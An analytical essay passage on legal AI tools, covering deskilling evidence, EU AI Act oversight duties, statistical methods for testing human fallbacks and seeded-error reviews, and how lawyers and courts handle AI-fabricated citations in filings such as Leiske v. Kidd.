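
The version the courts released in January 2026 does less. The Alaska Court System's *Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA)* explains that the assistant draws only on the court's own webpages and links to them in each answer. It doesn't give legal advice, predict outcomes or review documents, and the court keeps transcripts to check the answers later. For other areas of law, it sends people to the self-help pages rather than to a lawyer. The court system was still offering the assistant in May 2026.

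The builders wrote 91 test questions but found that checking the answers by hand took too long. They cut the list to 16, or 15 according to Court Leader's Advantage (2026). Tom Martin, whose company LawDroid built the assistant, expects to repeat such checks as vendors retire old models. A short list makes the checks quicker but gives only weak evidence that a new model is accurate. Even if the 16 questions were a random sample and the model got all of them right, its true error rate could be as high as 17%, at 95% confidence.

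*AI as a Gateway to Justice*, from Cyberjustice Laboratory, explains that Beagle Plus, a similar chatbot in British Columbia, searches legal websites for changes every night, while the Alaskan team vetted its questions and answers in advance. Vetted answers stay the same until someone edits them, so a nightly search picks up amendments sooner, but the new text may reach users before any lawyer has considered what it changes. In early 2025 Beagle Plus was right about 90% of the time, up from 70% with an older model, and legal experts had reviewed more than 5,300 of its conversations.

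### Whether people can still do the work

Falling back to lawyers works only if they can still do the work unaided. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge questioned whether operators in factories and power plants could do so. Designers automate the tasks they understand and leave the rest to the operator, who then gets the hardest cases with little practice. Skills fade without use, so an operator who has watched a machine for years may no longer be skilled enough to take over when it stops.

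Bainbridge also noted that operators used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing, which isn't possible in an emergency. A handover record gives a lawyer some of what those operators learned by watching, but it can't supply skill. Bainbridge warned that the first automated plants relied on people who had gained their skill by doing the job by hand. She concluded that owners may have to spend more on training as their machines become more reliable.

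The best-known recent evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, where software can mark possible growths as a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on Polish clinics that had begun to use such software routinely. After the clinics adopted it, doctors working without it found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 22.4% of examinations, down from 28.4%. Sánchez treats this only as a signal, because a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other changes in the clinics or their patients as the cause.

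*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a later trial, found no such loss. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The share of examinations in which experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm changed little, from 28.3% before AI to 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. For inexperienced doctors, the share rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% afterwards, but nearly all of that remaining gain disappeared once the researchers adjusted for which doctor did each examination.

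Chance could account for the difference between the two results. The Polish fall corresponds to an odds ratio of 0.73 (the odds of a detection afterwards divided by the odds before). For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the 95% range was 0.76 to 1.12, which is consistent with a loss nearly as large, and the Polish figure also has a margin of error. The studies also measured different things, and 13 doctors is a small sample. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) even reported better results in later examinations by trainees who had learned with AI.

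Law has one comparable experiment, and it surprised the people who ran it. Nicholas Bednar, David Cleveland, Allan Erbsen and Daniel Schwarcz of the University of Minnesota expected that students who began a task with AI would do worse once they lost it. They published the results in April 2026. About 100 second- and third-year law students took part, and Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?* describes their four tasks:

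1. Read five sources on an unfamiliar rule about property and write a memo that pulls them together, in up to 75 minutes. Half the students used Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the others had no AI.
2. Answer six multiple-choice questions in ten minutes, without AI or the sources.
3. Apply the rule to a client's facts in up to 60 minutes, without AI but with their own first memo to hand.
4. Revise that second memo in 20 minutes, with AI for everyone.

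AI improved the first memo by 50% to 70%, according to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*. According to the abstract reproduced in Centennial Man's *To AI or not to AI…* (2026), the students who had used AI did no worse on the multiple-choice questions and wrote better memos in the third task.

In the American Arbitration Association's podcast *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, Schwarcz said that the AI had helped students understand the rule and that they carried that understanding forward. His evidence is that the later advantage disappears when the analysis accounts for the quality of the first memo. But the students still had that memo in front of them in the third task, so better notes would produce the same pattern. The multiple-choice test is a cleaner measure of what they had learned because they took it without notes, and the published summaries report neither a loss nor a gain on it.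 Even if better notes explain the advantage, the result is encouraging for handovers, since it suggests that a lawyer works better from a good written account of the law, whether or not an AI helped write it.

AI helped less on the last task, where it improved the weaker memos but made the stronger ones worse. Schwarcz suspects that tired students with 20 minutes left accepted changes that blurred their meaning. A lawyer who takes over a matter two days before its deadline is under similar pressure, and should be wary of letting AI polish a draft she has already thought through.

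Most of the conflict between the law and endoscopy findings comes from differences in what the studies measured. Software did part of the looking for the Polish doctors for months, and researchers then tested that skill. The Minnesota students already knew how to read a case. They used AI for one memo, were told to check it against the sources, and began the next task within three hours. Bainbridge worries about people who stop practising for years or never start, which a three-hour experiment can't test. Schwarcz acknowledges this limit and still bans AI for his first-year students.

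Until someone runs a longer study, a firm would be unwise to assume that its lawyers will keep skills they no longer use. Bainbridge suggested giving operators a short period of manual control in every shift. A law firm could similarly have each lawyer research a few real matters a month without AI, in addition to any drills, using matters with distant deadlines. Those hours cost money and bring the firm no immediate return, so they will be among the first things it cuts when it gets busy.

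### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them. An overseer must be able to interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system in a safe state. Article 15 requires such systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and includes "backup or fail-safe plans" as one way to achieve this. Under Article 26, an organisation that uses such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

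Few of the tools that lawyers use fall under these articles. In justice, the high-risk list covers systems that help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case, and similar systems in alternative dispute resolution. It would probably cover an assistant like the Los Angeles one for default judgments if a European court adopted it. It does not cover a law firm's research tool, and probably doesn't cover a chatbot that only explains court procedure to the public. The shop owner would have to rely on her lawyer's professional duties and on the law of negligence.

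The articles also don't require a deadline for the human takeover or a record of what the person receives, which are the hardest parts of a legal handover. A limitation period keeps running after the system is stopped, so a court could meet the articles' wording with a stop button and a plan on paper and still leave a case untouched until it was too late.

Under the Act as passed in 2024, these duties would apply to the systems on that list from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing that date to 2 December 2027 at the latest. Anyone who applies the articles has to check which version is in force.

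## Testing the fallback

A firm can't know whether its fallback plan works until it tests the plan. The usual evidence about a legal tool is a test of its model, which doesn't cover the checks and review that follow. Suppose two firms use the same model, and 10% of its drafts contain an error. At one firm, the checks and reviewers stop 85% of these drafts, so 1.5% of all drafts go out with an error. At the other, they stop 40%, so 6% go out with an error. The model's test score is the same for both firms, and it also doesn't show how long a doubtful matter waits for a lawyer or whether the duty lawyer's telephone number is correct.

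The people who run a procedure can badly misjudge how well it works. *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery* (Grossman and Cormack, 2020) describes a 1985 study in which lawyers and paralegals searched documents about a train accident until they believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant ones. On average, they had found 20%. Testing each stage separately can also make a procedure look better than it is. If a keyword search finds 70% of the relevant documents, sorting software finds 70% of those, and reviewers recognise 70% of the relevant documents the software found, the whole procedure finds only 34%.

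### Replaying closed matters

The cheapest test is to run the system on work the firm has already finished. Grossman and Cormack suggest reusing a completed document review, with the earlier lawyers' decisions as the answer key. For legal advice, a firm could pick closed matters at random, enter each client's original question, and run the system's draft through every check and routing rule. The database has to contain the law as it stood on the day the client asked. Otherwise the system may fail the test for citing a statute that did not exist yet.

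One weakness of old matters as tests is that the model may have read during training how a published case ended. *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (Cormack and Grossman, 2026) raises a similar worry about a study by the law firm Redgrave, which used documents from the heavily publicized US opioid litigation. Unpublished matters that closed after the model's training cutoff are safer.

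The answer key may also be wrong. In the Redgrave study, junior lawyers and a senior expert judged the same documents. The juniors rejected 34% of the documents the expert called relevant, and the expert rejected 61% of the documents the juniors accepted. Cameron reports in *Gen AI TAR* that when the researchers later showed the expert the AI's reasoning on documents he had rejected, he changed his mind about ten. If he was right the second time, he had first missed at least 10 of 83 relevant documents, but Cameron points out that the AI may simply have persuaded him. When the system and the old file disagree, a firm should therefore ask another lawyer to decide, without telling her which answer came from the system.

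### Running the system beside lawyers

A replay has no waiting client or full queue. Hospitals get closer to real conditions with silent trials, also called shadow mode, which *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* defines as tests in the intended setting that do not affect patient care. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes one in Britain's National Health Service. Software analysed chest X-rays while radiologists worked as usual without seeing its output, and the researchers reviewed the results afterwards. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* explains that such a trial captures the real mix of cases, which older data may not.

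In a law firm, the lawyer would answer each question as before, and the system's answer would go into a log that she cannot open. Suppose they reach the same conclusion on 360 of 400 questions. A second lawyer examines the other 40 and finds that only the system was wrong on 22, only the first lawyer on 14, and both on four. The system has made 26 known errors, a rate of 6.5%. But the system and the first lawyer may also have made the same mistake on some of the 360 matching answers. The second lawyer checks 40 of these and finds one that is wrong, which suggests about nine shared errors and raises the system's estimated error rate to almost 9%.

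The log also shows which questions the system would have escalated and when. The firm can compare those times with its lawyers' diaries to find out whether anyone would have been free.

A trial of legal AI can't be completely silent. If the log shows that a lawyer has just given a real client the wrong deadline, the firm has to act, so someone must read disagreements about deadlines the same day.

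Hiding the output also limits what the trial can measure. The radiologists could not defer to output they never saw, so their trial was free of automation bias but could not show how strong that bias would be in normal use. Silent trials also vary in practice because medicine has no formal guidelines for them. Melissa McCradden, who leads a project to write such guidelines, wants the trials to become mandatory, according to the University of Adelaide's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*.

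### Planting errors in live work

A firm can measure what its reviewers catch by planting errors in drafts they are about to read. Airports test baggage screeners this way every day. Real bombs are so rare that screeners almost never see one, and people detect fewer targets when targets are rare, so software inserts stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs into images of real baggage. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger explain in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022) that this gives screeners regular feedback and shows employers what share of the inserted images they detect. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports who fall below a minimum detection rate must retrain and pass a test before they resume work.

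Riz à Porta and colleagues studied a European airport where screeners found 88% of the planted images on average. The researchers then asked 51 screeners to rate a sample of 600 images. The ratings imply that 34% of the planted images looked unrealistic. For example, a gun might seem to pass through the heel of a shoe, or lie on top of a small purse where no attacker would put it. The problem affected 65% of images projected onto loose items in a tray but only 8% of those projected onto bags. If screeners caught every unrealistic image, they caught about 82% of the realistic ones, so the published 88% could be about six points too high.

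A planted citation with an impossibly high volume number is too obviously fake to be a good test. Better test errors come from mistakes the firm has found in its own drafts, such as a misstated holding, which a tester can insert into a new matter. A tester can also delete a controlling case to create an omission.

Seeded errors can test both people and software. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM)* (2025), researchers planted errors in data they had taken from published studies and asked a language model to review it. The model detected few of the errors, although its comments were confident and cited page numbers.

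A planted error that reached a court would be a real one, so the firm needs safeguards.

1. A tester outside the review team records each seed and the original text in a register.
2. Seeds go only into internal drafts that are not due for several days.
3. The firm's email and filing software blocks any document that contains a registered seed.
4. When the review ends, or at a fixed hour if it has not, the software restores the original text.
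5. The tester reads every change that the reviewer made.

The last step matters because the reviewer may have relied on the false text when making other edits. If a planted case seemed to defeat one of the client's arguments, she may have deleted that argument, and restoring the citation would not bring the argument back.

Reviewers should know that the firm plants errors, but not where. They may read more carefully as a result, which is good for clients but makes the measured catch rate higher than it would be without the test.

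### An invented test with 60 errors

Suppose a firm plants 60 errors, the automatic checks catch 45, and reviewers catch six of the other 15. Nine errors escape, so the escape rate is 15%, with a 95% interval of about 8% to 26%.

The firm might have tried to predict this rate by testing the two layers separately. The checks miss 25% of the errors. If the reviewers read all 60 without seeing the checks' warnings and missed 18, or 30%, multiplying the two miss rates would give 7.5%, or four or five escaped errors, half the real number.

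| | Reviewers catch | Reviewers miss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks catch | 36 | 9 | 45 |
| Checks miss | 6 | 9 | 15 |
| Total | 42 | 18 | 60 |

Multiplying the two layers' miss rates gives the combined miss rate only if the layers miss errors independently. Here the reviewers miss 20% of the errors that the checks catch, but 60% of those that the checks miss. If the layers were independent, both would miss nine or more of the same errors in fewer than one test in 100.

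This is probably because some errors are hard for both. Suppose 40 of the 60 errors are easy, such as invented cases, and 20 are hard, such as misstated holdings and omitted authorities.

| Errors | Number | Missed by checks | Missed by reviewers | Expected to escape both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 40 | 1 | 5 | 40 × 1/40 × 5/40 = 0.1 |
| Hard | 20 | 14 | 13 | 20 × 14/20 × 13/20 = 9.1 |
| All | 60 | 15 | 18 | 9.2 |

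Multiplying within each group predicts the result almost exactly. In general,

escape rate = (checks' average miss rate × reviewers' average miss rate) + covariance

The covariance measures how much the two miss rates rise and fall together across errors. It is zero if they are unrelated. In this example it is about 7.9 percentage points, which doubles the escape rate.

This affects how the firm should train its reviewers. If they stopped missing easy errors, their own miss rate would fall from 30% to 22%, but about nine errors would still escape. If they instead halved their misses on hard errors, between four and five would escape.

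The 15% escape rate also depends on the mix of seeded errors. Nearly all the errors that escape are hard, so if half of the firm's real errors are hard, rather than a third as in the seeds, the escape rate will be about 23%. The seeds also don't show how often real errors occur, and neither do the benchmark errors that Liu and colleagues planted in half of their brief excerpts.

### Unannounced drills

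The most realistic test is to switch the system off without warning and see whether people can take over. The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) runs similar surprise tests, regularly trying to sneak guns and simulated bombs past its own checkpoints, according to the news site HSToday. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, observed 26 of these tests. GAO's *Aviation Security* reported that the tests had improved but that the TSA needed to do more about the weaknesses they exposed. A law firm could likewise run a drill and write a report without fixing the faults.

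To test the fallback, a partner might run a drill by blocking access to the model on an ordinary workday. A standby lawyer takes any real matter with a close deadline, and an observer can end the drill at any time. A colleague posing as the shop owner from the earlier example submits a question with nine days left to sue. The observer records when someone notices the outage, when a named lawyer accepts the matter, when that lawyer calls the client, and whether the lawyer finds the two-year limit from the handover record. In the earlier example, the record had to reach a lawyer's queue within a day and a half. If it takes three days in the drill, the plan has failed, even if everyone followed it.

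The firm should vary what it takes away in each drill. It can remove the database but leave the model running, or hold the drill while the limitation specialist is on holiday. It can also leave everything running and supply the repealed section in answer to a test question, to see whether the amendment check catches it.

Firms run too few drills to estimate a failure rate. A firm that passes 12 monthly drills in a row could still have a true failure rate as high as 22%, at 95% confidence. Drills are better at exposing particular faults, such as a deputy who has left the firm or a client list that nobody can open during an outage.

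### Sampling after release

Seeds and drills cover only the problems that someone thought to create. To find the others, the firm has to check a random sample of the work that it has already released. If *n* outputs contain no errors, the highest error rate consistent with that result at 95% confidence is

1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>

*Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) uses this exact bound for items that a filter has missed. With no errors in 300 outputs, the bound is 0.99%. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of drawing 300 clean outputs would be about 4.9%, and it would be smaller at any higher rate. With one error in the sample, the bound is about 1.6%.

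The bound assumes that the checkers find every error. If they find only two-thirds of errors, finding none in a sample of 300 shows that the error rate is below about 1.5%. In the 60-error test, reviewers caught only 40% of the errors that had passed the automatic checks, which would raise the bound to 2.5%. Released errors may be even harder to find, because they have already passed any review the firm gave them. The people who check the sample therefore need more time than ordinary reviewers, and they should research each question from scratch without seeing the first reviewer's notes.

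The firm can compare this sample with its seeded test. If 10% of drafts contain an error and 15% of those errors go undetected, 1.5% of released drafts contain an error, so a sample of 300 should contain four or five errors. The chance of it containing none is about 1%. If the checkers find none, they have probably missed some, or the drafts contain fewer errors than the firm thought.

A firm that does 20 checks a week needs 15 weeks to collect a sample of 300. If the vendor updates the model in week eight, the firm will have two smaller samples from different systems.

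### The elusion test

In an elusion test, litigation lawyers review a sample of the documents their software marked irrelevant. Elusion is the share of the sample they find to be relevant.

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that a sample of the discarded documents is necessary. Software could select identical documents from two collections, even if everything it discarded from the first was irrelevant and everything it discarded from the second was relevant. Someone who examines only the selected documents gets the same evidence in both cases, so no calculation from that evidence can put an upper limit on how much the software missed. They also show that to rule out *m* missed documents in a discarded pile of *N*, the reviewer has to examine a number proportional to *N*/*m*, or about 3*N*/*m* at 95% confidence if the sample contains no relevant documents. Ruling out 10,000 missed documents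 in a pile of four million takes a sample of about 1,200.

A legal AI system also passes over some material, such as contract clauses it marks as standard and passages it doesn't retrieve. A firm can sample the clauses in the same way. Sampling is unlikely to find a case the system missed, because a sample of 2,000 would almost never include the one controlling decision among 500,000. A firm can better test whether its safeguards catch such omissions by deleting known authorities from drafts.

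A low elusion figure can be meaningless. Grossman and Cormack give the example of a review that finds none of the relevant documents in a collection where 1% are relevant. Elusion is then only 1%. The sample size can also falsely reassure lawyers. They often examine 2,399 documents because that gives a margin of error of two percentage points. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) calls this an "odd fixation". If the true figure is about 2%, that margin covers everything from no missed documents to twice as many as estimated.

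Elusion also leaves out the documents that people wrongly rejected. ACEDS illustrates this with an invented collection of five million documents. Reviewers accept 250,000 and reject 750,000, and the software sets aside the other four million unread. A sample of the unread pile suggests that it contains 80,000 relevant documents, so the review seems to have found 250,000 of 330,000, or 76%. Samples of the other two groups show that 225,000 of the accepted documents and 300,000 of the rejected ones are relevant, so the review actually found 225,000 of 605,000, or 37%.

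Real reviews show similar gaps. *Comparison of Tools and Methods for Technology-Assisted Review* (O'Halloran, McManus and colleagues, 2024) compared the two methods on documents from an Irish lawsuit. ACEDS reports that in one instance an elusion sample put recall at 94%, while the fuller sample put it at 65%. In the Redgrave study, the elusion sample implied that the review had found 100% of the relevant documents, but an expert's blind review of a sample from the whole collection put the figure at 64%. The software was trained on the reviewers' decisions, so when they wrongly rejected a document, the next round of training treated the rejection as correct. Cormack and Grossman attribute much of the gap to differences between the junior lawyers' idea of relevance and the expert's, and don't regard either as infallible.

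In lawsuits against Uber and over insulin prices, federal courts have rejected plans to rely only on elusion samples, which are drawn from documents excluded from review, and ordered samples of the reviewed documents too. A legal AI firm should likewise sample both the drafts its lawyers approved or corrected and those the system released without a lawyer's review.

### Can statistics vouch for one document?

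Williams accepts sampling in document review, where the collection is fixed and the legal standard is a rate. He argues that statistical methods do not apply to a generated brief because it is "a particular writing, not a sample from a space of writings".

A low error rate doesn't guarantee that any one brief is correct. Even after 300 sound memos, the next may cite a case that does not exist, and the lawyer who signs it is still responsible.

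She can still use failure rates to decide where to spend her time, and Williams himself asks for a rate for each task. Suppose the firm's tests find that 5% of citations misstate a holding and that 0.1% of quotations still contain a wrong word after the automatic comparison. If reading a cited passage takes ten minutes, she can expect to find one misstated holding every three hours and 20 minutes. If comparing a quotation by eye takes two minutes, she can expect to find one misquotation about every 33 hours. If she has only one afternoon, she should read the cited passages.

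Grossman and Cormack compare the two kinds of evidence to surgery. A patient needs a surgeon whose methods have worked on similar patients and tests after her own operation. In law, the firm's test record is like the surgeon's record, and the check of the individual brief is like the tests after the operation.

Cameron raises the harder problem of legal work that has no yes-or-no answer key. A lawyer can judge whether each date in a chronology is right, but two competent lawyers may disagree about which events belong in it. Sampling can measure errors in the dates, but it helps much less when a chronology is accurate and still presents the client's case badly.

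### When to test again

A test result applies only to the system, the law and the people that the firm tested, so the firm needs to test again if any of them changes.

| What changed | Why the old result may not hold | What to run |
|---|---|---|
| The model or its version | It may make different errors, with different confidence | Replays and seeded errors, then new thresholds |
| A statute or leading case | The right answers have changed | Replays of the affected questions with a corrected answer key |
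| The task, court or language | The system has no record there | A period of parallel running |
| The database, prompt or checks | Different errors may get through | Seeded errors |
| The reviewers or their rota | Catch rates and waiting times may differ | Seeded errors and a drill |

Williams cites evidence that a model's performance can shift even while its name and version stay the same. Running the same small set of questions every week can catch large shifts.

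A new model can be more accurate overall and still be dangerous on some kinds of question. Suppose the old model answers 170 of 200 replayed questions correctly and the new one answers 176. The new model may have corrected 15 of the old model's errors but got nine questions wrong that the old model got right. If those nine are about limitation periods, the firm should send questions on that topic to a lawyer until it has found the cause.

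The firm also needs new material for each test. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari explain that results used to redesign a system can't also certify it. If the firm studies its nine escaped errors, writes a check that catches them, and plants the same 60 errors again, a perfect score shows only that the new check recognises those nine.

### What to track over time

The most useful measures are the escape rate for each type of error, the error rate in released work, the share of escalations that were unnecessary, and the time taken to hand work over to a lawyer. Like Garfield's low correction rate, a high share of drafts accepted unchanged is weak evidence of accuracy unless the same reviewers also catch deliberately planted errors.

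A change from one quarter to the next may be due to chance. If nine of 60 seeds escape detection in spring and six of 60 in summer, the firm has little evidence of improvement and should combine several quarters before drawing a conclusion. It also needs complete records. In 2016 GAO recommended that the TSA collect complete results from its planted images and analyse them nationally, because airports had not always submitted theirs.

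Time to handover is the time between a check failing and a competent lawyer accepting the matter with its record. An average can hide a late handover. If nine handovers take two working hours each and the tenth takes 30, the average is 4.8 hours, but the tenth client waits nearly four working days, which is too long if the matter can safely wait only a day and a half. The firm should therefore compare each handover with that matter's own latest safe date and investigate every late one.

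## Correcting a wrong analysis after it has reached a client or court

Seeded errors and sampling let a firm estimate how many mistakes escape its safeguards, but the firm still has to correct each one that does. A poor correction can be worse than none, because the client or judge then believes the problem is fixed.

### Six steps

In the earlier example, the firm finds that four other clients received the same outdated three-year answer as the shop owner. To correct an error like this, it has to do six things.

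1. Stop further reliance. The firm telephones anyone who may be about to act on the answer, and blocks the old section so that the system cannot use it again.
2. Return to the primary sources. A lawyer reads the statute or decision itself, because the tool that made the mistake may repeat it when asked to check.
3. Correct the reasoning as well as the citation. If the source does not support the claim, the lawyer finds one that does or withdraws the claim, along with any conclusion that depended on it.
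4. Tell those affected. These are the client and, if the error is in a filing, the court and the other side.
5. Search other matters for the same fault.
6. Record the cause, including which safeguards the error passed.

A lawyer should notify the court before the corrected brief is ready. She can write the same day to withdraw the doubtful passages and promise a new version once she has read every authority in it. This gives her time to do the reading without letting the judge rely on false law.

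The firm can use its log to search for other matters affected by the same error. If the log records which version of each section the system retrieved, the firm can list everyone who received an answer based on the old one. If the log contains only the text of the answers, a search for "three years" will miss any answer that gave just a date. The firm should call the clients with the earliest deadlines first, regardless of how much their claims are worth. If the error was in a filing, the search should start with the other filings in the same case. Sullivan & Cromwell re-read those before it submitted its corrected motion.

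A useful record of the cause would state that the database did not mark the old section as replaced and that nobody had yet switched on the amendment check. The firm can then repair both and plant a similar error to test the repairs. Recording only "human error" would be too vague to help prevent a repeat.

### Leiske v. Kidd

Vice Chancellor Will (2026) describes in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* how a Delaware lawyer corrected the punctuation of a faulty brief but left its reasoning unchanged. The case concerned advancement, in which one party pays another's legal costs while a lawsuit is under way. On 22 January 2026, Richard Rollo of the law firm Richards, Layton & Finger filed the brief for the plaintiffs. Five days later, the defendants told the court that the brief contained fictitious citations, fabricated quotations and invented legal propositions.

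On 28 January Rollo acknowledged that he had used generative AI to revise the text and that nobody had verified the citations, which he attributed to an oversight in a paralegal's review. He also filed a corrected brief, which removed the quotation marks around false statements of law but kept the statements. For example, it still cited *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.* for the principle that fiduciaries, such as company directors, nearly always have a financial stake aligned with the company they serve. *Perconti* is about spending corporate funds for personal benefit and doesn't contain that principle. Removing the quotation marks also made the error harder to find, because a text search for the quoted words could no longer expose it.

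The defendants wrote to the court again, listing the remaining misstatements and similar problems in the plaintiffs' earlier papers. On 29 January Rollo replied that the authorities "are real" and "support the arguments advanced". He complained that the defendants should have discussed the errors with him first, and accused them of seeking a "litigation advantage". Will rejected the complaint, writing that the rule requiring parties to confer exists to help them settle disputes, and that they have nothing to negotiate when a lawyer gives a court false citations.

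Will decided the appeal in the plaintiffs' favour on 2 February, six days after the defendants reported the errors, but kept the AI question open. On 1 July she ordered Rollo and his firm to show cause why she should not sanction them. She asked Rollo who had entered the prompts, how the output got into the brief, what instructions the paralegals had received and which databases they had used. She also asked why he had removed the quotation marks but kept the flawed propositions, and whether he had read the decisions himself before he filed the correction. The firm had to describe its AI policies, how it had communicated them, and its safeguards for future filings. Delaware's Rule 11 makes a firm jointly responsible for its lawyers' violations except in "exceptional circumstances", so Will invited the firm to show any. Other firms could use her questions as a template for recording the cause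 of an error.

Rollo and the firm apologised that month and asked her not to impose sanctions, according to Law360's *Richards Layton Apologizes For AI Errors In Chancery Case*. Law360's *Richards Layton Under Fire Amid Bid To Avoid AI Sanctions* reported that another firm then asked to submit more information about what it called inconsistencies in their account.

*Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the final ruling, on 13 November, Will ordered Rollo to pay $2,500 personally and did not penalize the firm. By Brinsa's account, Rollo chaired the firm's AI subcommittee and had used Perplexity Enterprise, which he was testing and the firm had not approved for general use. A junior lawyer and a paralegal checked the citations, and Rollo filed the brief without verifying the authorities himself. The firm's July 2025 policy required an experienced lawyer to review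 AI output, and more than 200 employees had completed its AI ethics training. Will treated these safeguards as exceptional circumstances. She saw no point in ordering Rollo to take a course, since he had completed several and led the firm's own training.

Her reasons concern whether it is fair for the firm to pay for one partner's conduct. They are weak evidence that such a policy prevents errors, because the policy relied on review by an experienced lawyer, and here the experienced lawyer filed the brief.

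### How courts respond to a correction

A lawyer in Delaware's federal court fared better by coming forward himself. He represented the plaintiff in a patent case, *Disruptive Resources, LLC v. Ballistic Barrier Products Inc*, and had drafted a reply brief with an AI tool called Strongsuit. While editing, he jumped between sections and missed a one-page passage that gave a patent term a different meaning from the one his client had argued for. When he discovered the problem, he told the opposing lawyers, and the two sides then wrote to the court. On 20 August 2026, Judge Choe-Groves declined to sanction him.

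Choe-Groves found that he had taken full responsibility, had not been evasive and had disclosed the errors quickly. She contrasted him with the lawyer in *Mata*, who kept silent about a case he could not find. Despite his candour, he still wasted the defendants' time, because he withdrew one section entirely and they had to withdraw the response they had written to it. The ruling also doesn't show the effect of candour alone, because his brief contained no invented cases. Its fault was an argument against his own client, which a citation checker would not have caught.

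Accepting blame may also have helped a local lawyer in the same court, where a magistrate judge spared him in November but sanctioned his two colleagues. According to Law360, the court itself had found the false authorities in that case. The local lawyer's smaller part in the work may have helped him just as much. The U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas (2026) found that all five lawyers who signed a set of faulty filings had broken the rules, then set the sanctions according to each one's role and released one from any further penalty.

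A quick apology does little good if it leaves out some of the errors. Klemchuk's *Sanctions for Misuse of AI in Court Submissions Increasing Sharply* describes *Jordan v. Chicago Housing Authority*, in which the plaintiffs reported one invented case in the authority's post-trial papers. The authority's lawyers apologised, said they had made an "exhaustive investigation", and traced the invented case to one lawyer's use of ChatGPT. Lead counsel argued that it was only one of the 58 cases cited. The plaintiffs then found 14 citations that did not support the claims they were cited for, and AI errors in two earlier filings.

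In December 2025 the Illinois court ordered the firm to pay $50,000 and one of its lawyers to pay $10,000. It found that the most serious misconduct occurred after the lawyers had had time to find and disclose the full extent of the errors. This firm also had a policy, which required lawyers to review AI output "meticulously", but the policy did not protect it as Richards Layton's did. The two courts applied different rules, and the Illinois court was also punishing the firm for understating the errors. A firm can avoid this by re-reading every filing in the case before it tells a judge how many errors there are.

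A false explanation of an error can have worse consequences than the error itself. Brinsa describes a federal prosecutor who filed fabricated quotations and then told the court that he had filed a draft by mistake, without mentioning that the errors came from an AI platform. The Justice Department's misconduct office found that he had knowingly and intentionally violated his duty of candour.

Lawyers should also write the apology themselves rather than leave it to the AI tool that made the error. In June 2025 Steven Feldman, a lawyer in New York, filed a brief full of false citations and was slow to correct them. Judge Katherine Polk Failla ordered him to explain, and she wrote in an opinion available from Law360 that his response also appeared to be written by generative AI. According to the National Law Review, the response contained a false citation, and a few days before the hearing he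 proposed another brief with more false citations.

The size of a sanction is a poor guide to how much candour helps. Law360's *Conn. Atty Fined $500 For AI-Generated Errors In Wage Suit* reports that the judge noted the lawyer's remorse and fined him only $500. By contrast, Law360 Pulse's *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use* concerns a lawyer whose filings contained at least 46 hallucinations. But a New York lawyer and his firm had to pay $10,500 even though he admitted his failure to verify, as Loudon (2026) reports in *Attorney, law firm sanctioned for AI mistakes in court filing*. The lawyers' responses differed, but so did the number of false citations and the harm they did. Published rulings also under-represent successful corrections, since a judge has little reason to write about an error that a lawyer fixed before anyone relied on it.

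Lawyers who report themselves can avoid being referred to the bar by a judge. In October 2025, a federal judge in Washington ordered a lawyer to pay a sanction but did not refer him to the bar, because the lawyer had already reported himself (Mehta, 2025).

Courts don't always accept a corrected document. The Maryland newspaper The Daily Record (2026) quotes a federal judge who refused to consider a mostly corrected brief because lawyers "are not entitled to a second bite at the apple". When a court refuses a correction, the client may lose even a sound argument.

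### Telling the client

The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 481 (2018) requires lawyers to tell a current client promptly about a material error. An error is material if a disinterested lawyer would conclude that it is reasonably likely to harm the client, or that it would reasonably lead the client to consider ending the representation even without harm. The *Leiske* plaintiffs won their appeal, but a client in their position might still want a different lawyer after learning that their current one had filed invented law without reading it.

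A missed limitation period clearly meets the test. The lawyer may first consult her firm's own counsel or its insurer, but not for so long that the delay harms the client. She may also have a conflict of interest, because the client now needs advice on whether to sue the firm.

According to the opinion, lawyers have no such duty to former clients, although they may have good practical reasons to warn them in time to limit the harm. This is a serious gap for a legal assistant that answers a question once and closes the matter. Suppose two of the four clients with the three-year answer have since left the firm. The opinion does not require anyone to warn them, even though they are the most at risk because no lawyer is watching their deadlines.

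English rules go further. The Solicitors Regulation Authority's code of conduct requires solicitors to be honest and open with clients when things go wrong. If a client suffers loss, the solicitor must put matters right where possible and explain fully and promptly what happened and its likely effect. The authority's definition of a client can include former clients.

Some US courts make sure clients find out about wrong analysis. In one case described in *ai sanction cases archive* (2025), a judge struck the plaintiff's briefs, ordered the lawyer to serve the ruling on the plaintiff, and dismissed the complaint for good.

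### The duty of candour to the court

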